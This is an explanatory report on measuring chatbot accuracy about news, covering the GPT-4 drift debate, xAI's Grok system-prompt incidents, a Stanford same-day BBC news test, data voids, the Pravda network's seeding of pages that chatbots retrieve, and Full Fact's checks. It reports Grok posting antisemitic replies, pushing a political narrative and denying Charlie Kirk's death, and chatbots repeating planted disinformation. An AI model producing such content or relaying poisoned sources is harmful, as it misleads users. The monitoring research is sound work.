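| Code, runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code, passes tests after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |

GPT-3.5 moved in the opposite direction on several tasks, including prime numbers. The researchers also measured some of the random variation by running the same version twice. This changed only 2.8% of GPT-3.5's survey answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% changed between March and June, which is good evidence of a real change.

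Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model's capability is different from its behaviour. A model acquires its capability during its long initial training, while companies adjust its behaviour more cheaply and more often. A change in behaviour can hide a capability without removing it.

They also found a flaw in the first test. All 500 numbers in it were prime, so the right answer was always yes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version did the divisions that the problem required. GPT-4 had switched from one guess to the other, which looked like a collapse in accuracy because the first test contained only primes.

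The revised paper's 84% is weaker evidence of a lost skill than it looks, because its composite numbers included easy ones, such as 16,450, which is divisible by ten. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with any factor below 30. A model that spotted easy factors and otherwise answered "prime" would do well on the paper's numbers but badly on theirs.

The other tasks also fit their account. In the happy-number puzzle, which involves repeatedly adding up the squares of a number's digits, the researchers asked GPT-4 to think step by step. The March version did so and wrote about 2,160 characters on average, while the June version wrote ten. Without that request, accuracy was 27% in March and 32% in June, so the drop in accuracy came mostly from the June version no longer following the instruction. In the coding task, the June version's code was more likely to pass its tests, but the model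 put formatting marks around it that stopped it from running as delivered.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence GPT-4 had lost capability, though slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out. This does not show that GPT-4 kept every skill. The code results come close to showing that it kept its programming ability, but nobody demonstrated a wording that restored the March score on the happy numbers task. Their argument also assumes that the underlying model stayed the same. If a company moves a product to a smaller model, or reduces the time the model spends on each answer, rewording the question may not help.

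Zou, a co-author of the study, was also cautious, telling Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were improving or declining. But in August 2026, Metaxa and Engler still cited the study as showing substantial deterioration in code generation and mathematics. For code, that description fits the full responses users received, but not the programs those responses contained.

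A news monitor measures how a chatbot behaves, and a wrong death toll misleads the reader even if another wording of the question would have produced the right one. But when accuracy falls, the new version may be responding differently to the wording rather than being worse at finding facts. Before reporting that it is worse, the people running the monitor should try a few rewordings of the questions that went from right to wrong. The prime number example is also relevant to monitors that test only false claims. A chatbot that starts answering "no" to everything will appear to improve on such a test, so the question set needs some surprising claims that are true.

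### Grok's altered instructions

In 2025, xAI explained several sudden changes in the answers given by its chatbot Grok. The explanations are the company's own, but they are much more specific than those outsiders usually get.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat quotes xAI's statement that the unauthorized change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter reviews, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of its prompts on GitHub.

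An earlier change shows how a prompt edit can look like a search fault. In February, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore all sources saying that Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. Anyone tracking Grok's citations would have seen certain outlets disappear, as if the publishers had blocked the crawler. Fortune (2025) reports that users found the instruction because Grok's prompt was public, and xAI then removed it.

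In a worse incident, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. The bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled it after 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes how xAI's staff looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. They blamed three lines, which told Grok to be unafraid of offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

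Only xAI could run that experiment, but a monitor could have narrowed down the cause. The fault affected the bot on X but no other service that used Grok's models, so comparing the bot's answers with the API's would have suggested that the model was not the cause. The old instructions also forbade links and citations, so a sudden absence of sources would have been another clue. A monitor that ran once a week would probably have missed the fault.

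Outsiders who tried to identify the lines got them wrong. Willison read xAI's published prompts and guessed that the cause was two other instructions, one about media bias and one about politically incorrect claims. The lines that xAI blamed two days later had never appeared in the published prompts. Willison also relayed the programmer Ian Bicking's doubt that a prompt alone was to blame, since similar changes do not make other companies' models produce Nazi content. If Bicking was right, the cause was a combination of model and prompt, as in the invented case where only the new model with the new pages failed.

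Within days, Grok was answering "MechaHitler" again, but for a different reason. xAI said that when people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web because it had none, and found posts about the earlier scandal. The retrieved pages caused the answer, but xAI again edited the prompt, telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Someone monitoring only the answers would have mistaken this for a return of the first fault. Turning search off would have distinguished the two.

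### What companies disclose

Willison complained in 2023 that the lack of release notes might be the biggest story in the dispute over GPT-4. Companies have since begun to publish more, and Metaxa and Engler partly credit researchers who measured ChatGPT's drift.

OpenAI's release notes now give a date for each announced update, which a monitor can compare with its own charts, but they contain much less information about the size of each update's effect. In the 3 March 2026 entry for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI promises more accurate answers, better results from web searches and fewer caveats, but gives no figures. All three changes could shift a news monitor's scores.

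Companies can also publish release notes late. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two of its settings, and accidentally reduced it at a third, Extended. OpenAI explained this in an entry dated 4 February, when it restored the Extended setting. For 25 days, anyone who had chosen Extended for greater accuracy got less thinking than before under the same model name. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring had found an increase in content flagged as problematic. A study that tested the chatbot every two weeks could have missed that version.

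ChatGPT's release notes don't list every change. OpenAI may adjust a tool, edit a system prompt or test a feature on some users without recording it. New models also reach users gradually, so a particular account may change on a different date from the one in the notes.

In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading chatbots, while OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not. Under the EU's code of practice for AI companies, signatories are expected to include the prompt in a report on each model, but that report goes to regulators.

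Published system prompts can explain changes in a chatbot's answers that researchers might otherwise attribute to the model. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that the older prompt named the US president because Claude might otherwise deny that Trump had taken office in 2025. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which had more recent training data. Both versions would therefore have given the same answer to a question about the president, 4.6 because of its prompt and 4.7 because of its training data. The newer prompt also allowed Claude to decline to give a one-word answer on a contested issue, which could lower its score on any test that rewards a plain yes or no, even if its answers were just as accurate.

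However, Anthropic's disclosure has a large gap for news. The company publishes one core prompt per model, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. It says that chats with search turned on use other versions, which it does not publish. Anyone monitoring answers about today's events is therefore almost certainly testing a model whose prompt they cannot read.

Information about the models themselves is even scarcer. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Google, OpenAI, xAI and three other companies scored zero in the category for basic facts about the model.

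Retirement schedules are the most precise of these records. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available API models, three months for specialised variants (including the chat versions), and sometimes only two weeks for previews. GPT-5, for example, shuts down on 11 December 2026, six months after the announcement. OpenAI makes an exception where safety or legal compliance requires faster action. It advises customers to run typical requests on both the old model and its replacement before they switch, and a monitor needs to make the same comparison.

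The schedule covers models, but OpenAI publishes no equivalent for changes to the search index, the outside search providers or the filters. For a while, developers could request dated versions of GPT-4o with search included. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives their shutdown date as 23 July 2026. A monitor that relied on one of them and saved no pages lost both the old model and its search results that day.

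## Measuring accuracy on the day's news

In a Stanford-led study published in May 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues measured how well chatbots answer questions about events only hours old. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they asked six models with web search 150 new questions a day, a total of 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. Each day's questions came from that day's reports by six BBC services: US & Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish.

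### How the test worked

Each day, software collected the top articles from each service. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the six models tested, then wrote 25 questions per service, each with five options. The questions asked for details that usually appear only in the original article, such as an exact figure or a named source. One Hindi question asked when and where a Lamborghini had crashed in Kanpur. The wrong options were plausible, so that a chatbot relying on a different article about the same subject would tend to pick one.

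After a shooting in British Columbia, for example, one question asked for the province's rate of gun licences. The right option was 6,240 per 100,000 people, or 6.24%, and one of the wrong ones was 7.7%, roughly the rate among adults across Canada. GPT-5 found the number of licences and the population, miscalculated the rate as 6.05%, and chose the right option. The figures it found actually give 6.96%, almost exactly halfway between the two options. Without options to choose from, it would probably have given a wrong figure.

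The software sent the questions to all six models at the same time, at about 3 p.m. in each region, so that none could draw on later reports than the others. Technical faults delayed at least two rounds, but every model still answered the same day's questions.

### Accuracy with and without options

| Model | All questions | US & Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
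| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

The best scores are high even compared with those on RealTime QA's weekly quizzes, where the top systems had reached the low 80s by 2024. But people who ask chatbots about the news don't supply five possible answers. On 6 April, the researchers asked a new set of 150 questions both with and without the options. Average accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 71% without.

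Lucky guesses explain only part of the 16-point fall. A chatbot that knew 71% of the answers and guessed the rest at random from five options would score 76.8%. The other ten points probably come from eliminating unlikely options and seeing what kind of answer was expected. The judge models also counted "I could not find" as wrong, so part of the fall may be due to non-responses rather than false statements.

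The fall ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. Gemini 3 Pro's result excludes Hindi and French because of missing data, which probably makes it look better. According to the paper, the models ranked in the same order in both formats, but the scores on the project's website put Claude second with options and fourth without. This change of order means little, because Claude led Grok by only one question in 150 with options.

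### The gap in Hindi

Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five services. All six models did worst in Hindi. Without GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, Stanford HAI gives an error rate of about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% elsewhere. Accuracy did not drop this way in French, Arabic, Russian or Turkish, so the problem was not common to all languages other than English.

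The citations suggest that reliance on English sources is one cause of the lower accuracy in Hindi. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site. Across all six services, nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English. English pages often cover the same subject with different figures, as in the question about Indian sailors. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education stories, and the models answered questions about these less accurately in every language. But accuracy was still lower in Hindi when only education stories were compared, so the choice of subjects explains just part of the gap.

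The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in Delhi would get. To test for this, researchers would need to vary location and language separately, as Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did in *Web search in Latin America*. They asked four models and three search engines about 1,901 events from spring 2025 in nine countries. They asked in English and in the local language, with the user's location set to the United States or to the country concerned. For local users asking in their own language, 41.3% of the news outlets the search engines returned were domestic. The models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower.

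A local setting therefore did not give people as much local news as an ordinary search would have. This suggests that moving the servers to India would not have fully closed the Hindi gap, but the evidence is indirect because Kerche and colleagues used older models, studied a different region and counted sources instead of checking answers.

### Turning search off

Suzgun and colleagues also asked four of the models the US & Canada questions with search off, to find out how much they depended on it. Accuracy fell by 31 percentage points for GPT-5 and 46 for Grok 4. Grok 4's average rose from 0.8 to 12.2 wrong answers a day, out of 25.

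Without search, the models answered 51–61% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% expected from random guessing, although their training data ended at least a year before the events. Many of the day's stories were new developments in familiar subjects, so background knowledge helped the models rule out options.

A monitor that uses multiple choice should run some questions with search off in every round. Otherwise, when a company introduces a model with more recent training data, a rise in the score could look like an improvement in search. In Hindi, search added as little as 15 points to GPT-5's accuracy, which is consistent with the model finding the wrong pages.

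### Why the answers were wrong

Retrieval accounted for more than 70% of the 1,497 wrong answers:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found no suitable page | 38.8% |
| Used a related page with different facts | 32.7% |
| Had the right information but gave a malformed or mismatched answer | 9.2% |
| Preferred its own reasoning to the page | 8.2% |
| Attached the fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
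| Misread the right page | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or used old information | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualification, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

In an example of the third cause, GPT-5 submitted option A for a question about an Indian intelligence agency, then explained that the agency belonged to the Cabinet Secretariat, which was option D.

Some of the "wrong" answers may have been as good as the BBC's. When asked for the average audience of the television drama *Dawson's Creek*, Grok calculated 4.95 million from figures for each season and chose five million. The BBC had written "about six million", so the answer counted as an error. The study therefore measures agreement with a BBC article, which is usually but not always the same as being right. The researchers say such cases had a limited but not negligible effect on the scores.

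Bad searching and bad reasoning are also harder to tell apart than the table suggests. The BBC reported that the Canadian series *Heated Rivalry* cost less than C$5 million (US$3.6 million) an episode. Claude found two sources with the Canadian figure and a third that gave "$3.6 million", and it chose C$3.6 million. The study presents this as a failure of retrieval and grounding, although Claude had found the right figure and mistaken the currency of another.

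In a newer test, reasoning accounted for more of the failures. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, examined the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They first checked whether the pages each model had found contained the necessary information. They then asked the question again with only the correct pages, and once more with those pages mixed in with the other search results. If a model succeeded with the correct pages alone but failed with the mixture, the other results had caused the error. These distracting results were the main cause of failure, ahead of poor retrieval.

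The two findings are compatible because the questions were different. The BBC questions were about obscure details that a chatbot could miss by not finding the right article. Hu and colleagues chose questions about changing facts, for which old and new versions are both online. Many of these questions came from a set whose writers had revised each one until leading models failed. A monitor that saves the retrieved pages can run the same checks on the errors it finds, rather than assume that either result applies to them.

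### False premises

For four days, the researchers also altered US & Canada questions so that each contained one subtle falsehood, and added a sixth option such as "insufficient information". They put 100 of these questions to each of four models:

| Model | Ordinary questions, right | False-premise questions, right | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
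| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

Gemini 3 Pro detected the most false premises but was less accurate than Grok. A false premise counted as detected only if the model pointed it out or corrected it in its reasoning, while accuracy depended only on the final choice. One question was what percentage of Project 2025's policies the White House had started or completed, according to the Heritage Foundation. The BBC's figure, 53%, came from the Center for Progressive Reform instead. A chatbot could point out this mistake and still choose 53%, or it could find no Heritage figure and choose "insufficient information" without detecting the mistake. Grok often chose the right answer because its search found the facts, even when it did not point out the false premise.

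The two abilities seem partly related, since GPT-5 was worst at both. Each model answered only 100 questions, so the nine-point difference in accuracy between Gemini and Claude could be due to chance. GPT-5's low score is harder to attribute to chance, because it stayed between 12% and 28% on each of the four days. Random guessing would have scored about 17%.

The multiple-choice format makes it hard to tell how badly these answers would mislead a user. One question said that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. In fact, his father, the civil rights leader, had died. GPT-5 correctly gave the son's full name but did not say that he was alive, so a user would have kept the false belief. In ordinary conversation, a warning about the premise may be more useful than the right choice from a list. The researchers also made the falsehoods deliberately subtle and tested only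 in English, so the 19% figure does not estimate how often GPT-5 is right when real users make mistakes.

### Which chatbots and stories the scores describe

The study describes its six systems as commercial chatbots in production, but the researchers reached them through APIs, whose answers can differ from those of the consumer apps. They did use each company's own search tool, which is closer to real use than a search tool built by researchers. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 two months earlier, so GPT-5 was no longer its newest model. GPT-5's 85% score may not reflect what most ChatGPT users were getting in February.

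Gemini 3 Flash came first on questions it had written itself. The researchers' checks suggest that this gave it an advantage of at most about one percentage point. That could account for its 0.6-point lead over Grok, so the study can't establish which was better.

Using BBC stories could have made the test easier or harder. The BBC is prominent and other outlets usually cover the same events, so the facts are easier to find than those in a small local newspaper, but the BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers. Claude and GPT-5 almost never linked to the BBC but still answered 90.4% and 85.0% of the questions correctly, so most of the facts must have been available elsewhere. The two Gemini models linked to the BBC in 4.1% and 6.9% of their answers. Those figures may be too low, because Gemini's API often returned redirect addresses that the researchers' software could not trace to the original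 site.

### Results from newer models

Companies have since released newer models, and the closest comparisons come from tests that are not limited to same-day news. *NewsBench* (2026), the paper on Forum AI's test of four chatbots, reports at least one false claim in 8.9% of answers from ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, 24.6% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a little over 40% each from Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. This ranking is very different from the BBC test's, in which Grok came second and GPT-5 fifth.

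One reason is that the tests measure different things. In the BBC test, an answer needed only one correct detail, and errors elsewhere did not count. Forum AI's judges checked every claim, so longer answers had more chances to fail. If an answer contains ten independent claims and each has a 3% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is 26%. Many of the errors were small, such as a share price off by a few dollars. In a more serious case, Claude attributed two quotations about campaign strategy to the congressman Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier.

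OpenAI's models may also have improved more than the others. GPT-5.4 came first in Hu and colleagues' test with 70.1%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 49.3%. But neither test included GPT-5, so comparing them cannot show whether OpenAI's models improved or the questions changed. Forum AI calls the trend across chatbots "encouraging", but its announcement gives no scores from earlier rounds. Finding out whether accuracy on same-day news has risen since February would require repeating the BBC test with the same method.

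### Planning a longer monitor

The 14 days of scores show how much such a monitor's results can be expected to vary from day to day. The standard deviation of the daily score was between 1 and 2 percentage points for each of the top three models, 2.8 for Claude and 2.9 for GPT-5. With 150 independent questions a day, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 2.4 for Claude and 2.9 for GPT-5. Almost all the variation could therefore come from chance differences in the questions the software wrote each day.

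With these figures, a monitor can estimate the smallest change it would detect 80% of the time, using the usual 5% significance level and new questions every day:

| Series | Comparing single days | Comparing weeks | Comparing four-week periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 150 questions a day | 6.7 points | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| GPT-5, 150 questions a day | 11.5 points | 4.3 points | 2.2 points |
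| GPT-5 in Hindi, 25 questions a day | 34 points | 12.9 points | 6.4 points |

The last row assumes a daily standard deviation of 8.6 points, which is what chance would give with 25 questions. The standard deviation in the study was only 6.4, but a monitor should not count on it being that low. Even a ten-point fall in Hindi accuracy could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of two weeks, so tracking each language separately requires far more than 25 questions a day in each.

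Two weeks of data cannot show how scores differ between a quiet month and one with an election or a war, or rule out an extra two or three points of daily variation for GPT-5. A longer monitoring project should use these figures for its first month and then calculate its own.

A model's average score can also stay level when gains on some questions offset losses on others. The BBC test could not detect this because it never repeated a question. *LiveSearch* (2026) tests models on financial questions whose wording stays fixed while a program recalculates the right answers from live data. Over three consecutive days, the right answer changed for 70% of the questions. A monitor could add a few dozen questions of this kind, such as one asking for the rupee's current exchange rate, and record the result for each question separately.

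## Measuring answers while a story is breaking

The BBC test covered facts that a published article had already settled. In the first hours of a story, no such article may exist yet. Reporters need time to reach witnesses and officials, but anyone can post a rumour immediately, and other accounts and websites copy it. An hour after a ferry sinks, a search may return two short agency reports and forty pages claiming that the crew fled. Those pages may all derive from one post, but a chatbot can treat them as independent sources.

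Exact details, even nonsensical ones, can make a rumour more persuasive to a language model. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models weigh conflicting sources. When a source described its methods, adding impossible statistics increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones.

Reliable pages are unstable too. The reported death toll in Lisbon rose from 15 to 17, then fell to 16, in less than a day. Chatbots then add their own errors, which people repost as evidence and later searches can find. Many people ask chatbots for information while a story is breaking. The Digital Forensic Research Lab analysed more than 100,000 posts in which X users asked Grok about the Israel-Iran war during its first three days, according to Michigan Public (2025).

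### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which searches return few or no reliable pages, so unreliable ones dominate. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), the researcher danah boyd traces the idea to 2016, when she and Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's Bing noticed people trying to capture search terms that hardly anyone used. Most voids are harmless until something makes many people search for the same term, and the report *Data voids* gives breaking news as an example. Reporters usually fill the void as they publish, but in a small language it may remain. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examines an AI service for voters in an Icelandic referendum and reports that trustworthy Icelandic pages were thin or absent for many of the service's questions.

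A monitor can track how much reliable information is available about a claim by entering each question into an ordinary search engine in every round and saving the first page of results. It can then count the pages that address the claim and how many of those are reliable.

According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, finds that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. NPR gives no figures. The finding fits the idea of a data void, but poorly covered subjects may also be harder for other reasons, such as obscure names or unsettled facts.

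NPR also reports that Wack and other researchers found that fact checks can greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports a test of this effect, in which four models were each asked nine times about 63 fabrications from eight influence operations, giving 2,268 answers. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers and repeated it in 3%. The other 16% would have left a user unable to tell whether the story was true. The models rejected the fabrication in 93% of answers when at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked it, and in 76% when none had.

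Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which newspapers also cover, so the fact checks may not explain the whole 17-point gap. In the exploratory analysis, models echo the wording of published corrections, which suggests that fact checks affect answers through training data. If so, they would help only after a company has trained a new model, which is too late for someone asking about a ferry that sank this morning.

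In the first hours, a correction has to reach the chatbot through retrieval. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested how much the right page can matter by having 15 models predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. With summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best set-up scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without them. The higher score is close to an upper limit, because the summaries came from the articles that explained the ratings, and no such article exists an hour after an event.

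### The dispute over the Pravda network

Propagandists can also fill a void on purpose. There is a dispute over whether Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites, does this effectively. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages.

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, wrote that the network was "deliberately infiltrating" the pages that chatbots retrieve. They work for NewsGuard, which had put 15 of the network's false stories to ten chatbots. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and two colleagues ran their own test that April and replied in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in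 *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far fewer false answers:

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Test material | 15 false stories | 13 prompts |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.55% of answers | 5% (21 of 416) |
| Cited a Pravda site | 7 of the 10 chatbots | 8% of answers (34 of 416) |

Gizmodo reports that 48.22% of the answers NewsGuard collected were debunks and 18.22% were non-responses. Together with the 33%, these figures fit a total of 450 answers, which would mean NewsGuard asked each chatbot about each story in three wordings. NewsGuard's usual three wordings include a request to write propaganda. If it used them here, the 33% doesn't estimate what people get when they ask neutrally. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its grading rules, that it chose obscure prompts designed to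 evade safety filters, and that it confused repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation.

Their own test used the consumer products at default settings. On 22 April 2025, they entered each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, five matched very specific claims found only on Pravda sites, and three concerned broad claims that reputable media had already debunked. Of the 34 citations of Pravda, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 from the specific claims and none from the broad ones. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite Pravda when nothing better is available.

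The averages are low, but the products differed widely. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, which cited the network in roughly three out of ten answers. Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used the link to support a false claim. Of the other 30, only one explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

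The pattern of citations is good evidence that chatbots use Pravda mainly where reliable pages are missing. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a network trying to influence chatbots would do best to target those subjects. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create such a void artificially. NewsGuard's evidence of intent is also indirect. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet some of its pages have only about 1,000 visitors a month, according to DW. That suggests the articles are meant for machines, but the network could also be an inefficient operation paid by volume.

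The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, had already blamed data voids in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. In Lawfare in June 2025, Sadeghi described voids and deliberate "grooming" as separate causes of chatbots' errors. The two sides still disagree about how much difference the Pravda network itself makes. To measure that, researchers could pair false stories that Pravda has spread with false stories that it has ignored and that reliable outlets cover just as thinly. If chatbots did worse on the Pravda stories, the network's articles would be having an effect.

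Counting only links to Pravda's websites would underestimate how often chatbots draw on the network. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting the sites in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on the Russian platform VK instead. But Alyukov and colleagues still found Copilot citing Pravda sites in April, so Microsoft's fix must have been incomplete or temporary. Chatbots also cite other Russian sources. Euronews (2026) reported in July that Mistral Small 3.2 had supported a false story about President Zelenskyy mining cryptocurrency, citing an "investigation" by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions.

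Publishers may be widening the voids by blocking AI crawlers. At an event in March 2026, a speaker from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, argued that this leaves a gap for authoritarian state media (FDD, *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools*, 2026). The BBC test suggests that blocking matters less for big stories, since Claude and GPT-5 got most answers right while almost never linking to the BBC. The argument is more convincing for stories that only one or two outlets cover.

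### Full Fact's questions before and after publication

Since February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been asking chatbots about false claims just before it publishes a fact check, and again afterwards. The reporter who writes the fact check drafts a neutral question that a reader might ask. Full Fact sends it through APIs to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini.

In the first five months it listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Several entries cover more than one model, so the list contains more wrong answers than that:

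| Model | Wrong before publication | Same error listed after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 23 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 6 |

These numbers are not error rates, because Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked. The list also doesn't show whether all 60 answers had a second test.

At least 27 of the 33 entries from before publication concern pictures or video. Most of the models treated an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok and ChatGPT both misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as showing one in Tel Aviv.

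Some errors persisted after publication. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission real. Grok did the same with a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant and an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and kept labeling real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. It also kept misdating a video of a march in London.

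Grok invented a quotation from New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. After Full Fact published its article, Grok withdrew the quotation but wrongly denied that Mamdani was the mayor. Graders who checked only the quotation would have counted this as a full correction.

Other answers improved, but an improvement after publication doesn't prove that the fact check caused it. Random variation alone would produce many apparent corrections. Suppose a chatbot gets each question wrong in 40% of attempts, both before and after the fact check. If researchers repeat only the questions it got wrong the first time, about 60% of the new answers will be right. Other outlets may also have debunked the claim in the meantime. Full Fact requested ChatGPT and Grok by general names, so OpenAI or xAI could have replaced the model between the two tests.

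The evidence is better where the corrected answer cited Full Fact's article, because the chatbot had clearly found it. Grok cited the article about a fake picture of burning ambulances, and one Gemini model cited the article about a false story that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Even so, the chatbots might have found another correction if Full Fact had published nothing.

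A stronger test would be to ask a chatbot each question ten times shortly before a fact check is published and ten times shortly after, and to ask at the same times about a similar false claim that nobody has checked yet. If wrong answers fell from eight to two on the checked claim and from eight to six on the other, the fact check would probably account for about four of the six corrections.

The companies dispute how well the exercise represents their products. OpenAI told Full Fact that an API test differs from the consumer app, and objected that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images. The second objection is serious because the test consisted mostly of pictures, and a model that cannot open a link may be guessing. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. But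 Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, so the result is weak evidence of what users saw before the fact checks came out.

### A Chinese plane, June 2025

On the second day of the Israel-Iran war, posts on X claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. The evidence was a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24. Both Flightradar24 and the airline, Cargolux, said that no Cargolux plane had entered Iranian airspace. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, link to several of the posts, and because X builds the time into each post's number, it is possible to reconstruct the sequence:

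| Time since the first linked post | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | A user posts the claim, 4:00 a.m. universal time on 14 June |
| 26 hours | Grok's account on X treats the landing as real |
| 60 hours | Perplexity's account says "multiple credible reports" confirm it |
| About 3 days | The Telegraph publishes the claim |
| 6 days | Six of 11 chatbots repeat it to NewsGuard as fact |

NewsGuard attributes the chatbots' errors partly to reputable newspapers that had spread the story. That may explain the answers on the sixth day, but Grok and Perplexity endorsed the claim before the Telegraph's article appeared. By the sixth day, the misleading pages included ones a chatbot would normally be right to trust, so this was no longer a simple data void. A dated answer key should mark such a claim as disputed from the moment the airline denied it, even if newspapers had not yet corrected their articles.

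NewsGuard tested the 11 chatbots only once, so its result can't show whether the six that answered wrongly had been wrong since the first day, or whether the other five had been wrong earlier.

### The killing of Charlie Kirk, September 2025

The conservative activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead at a university in Utah on Wednesday, 10 September. That day, Grok replied to X users that Kirk had survived and that the video was a "meme edit". One reply included the fact that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death, but still described the event as a meme, according to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*. Grok had found reliable reports and misread them, so a lack of reliable reports did not cause that error.

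By Thursday morning, Grok's answers seemed to reflect that Kirk was dead, but CBS News found a dozen Grok posts from that day that described him as alive. Perplexity's X account made the same mistake that day. A monitor that queried Grok once on Thursday could have recorded either a correction or a persistent error, depending on the exact time of the query.

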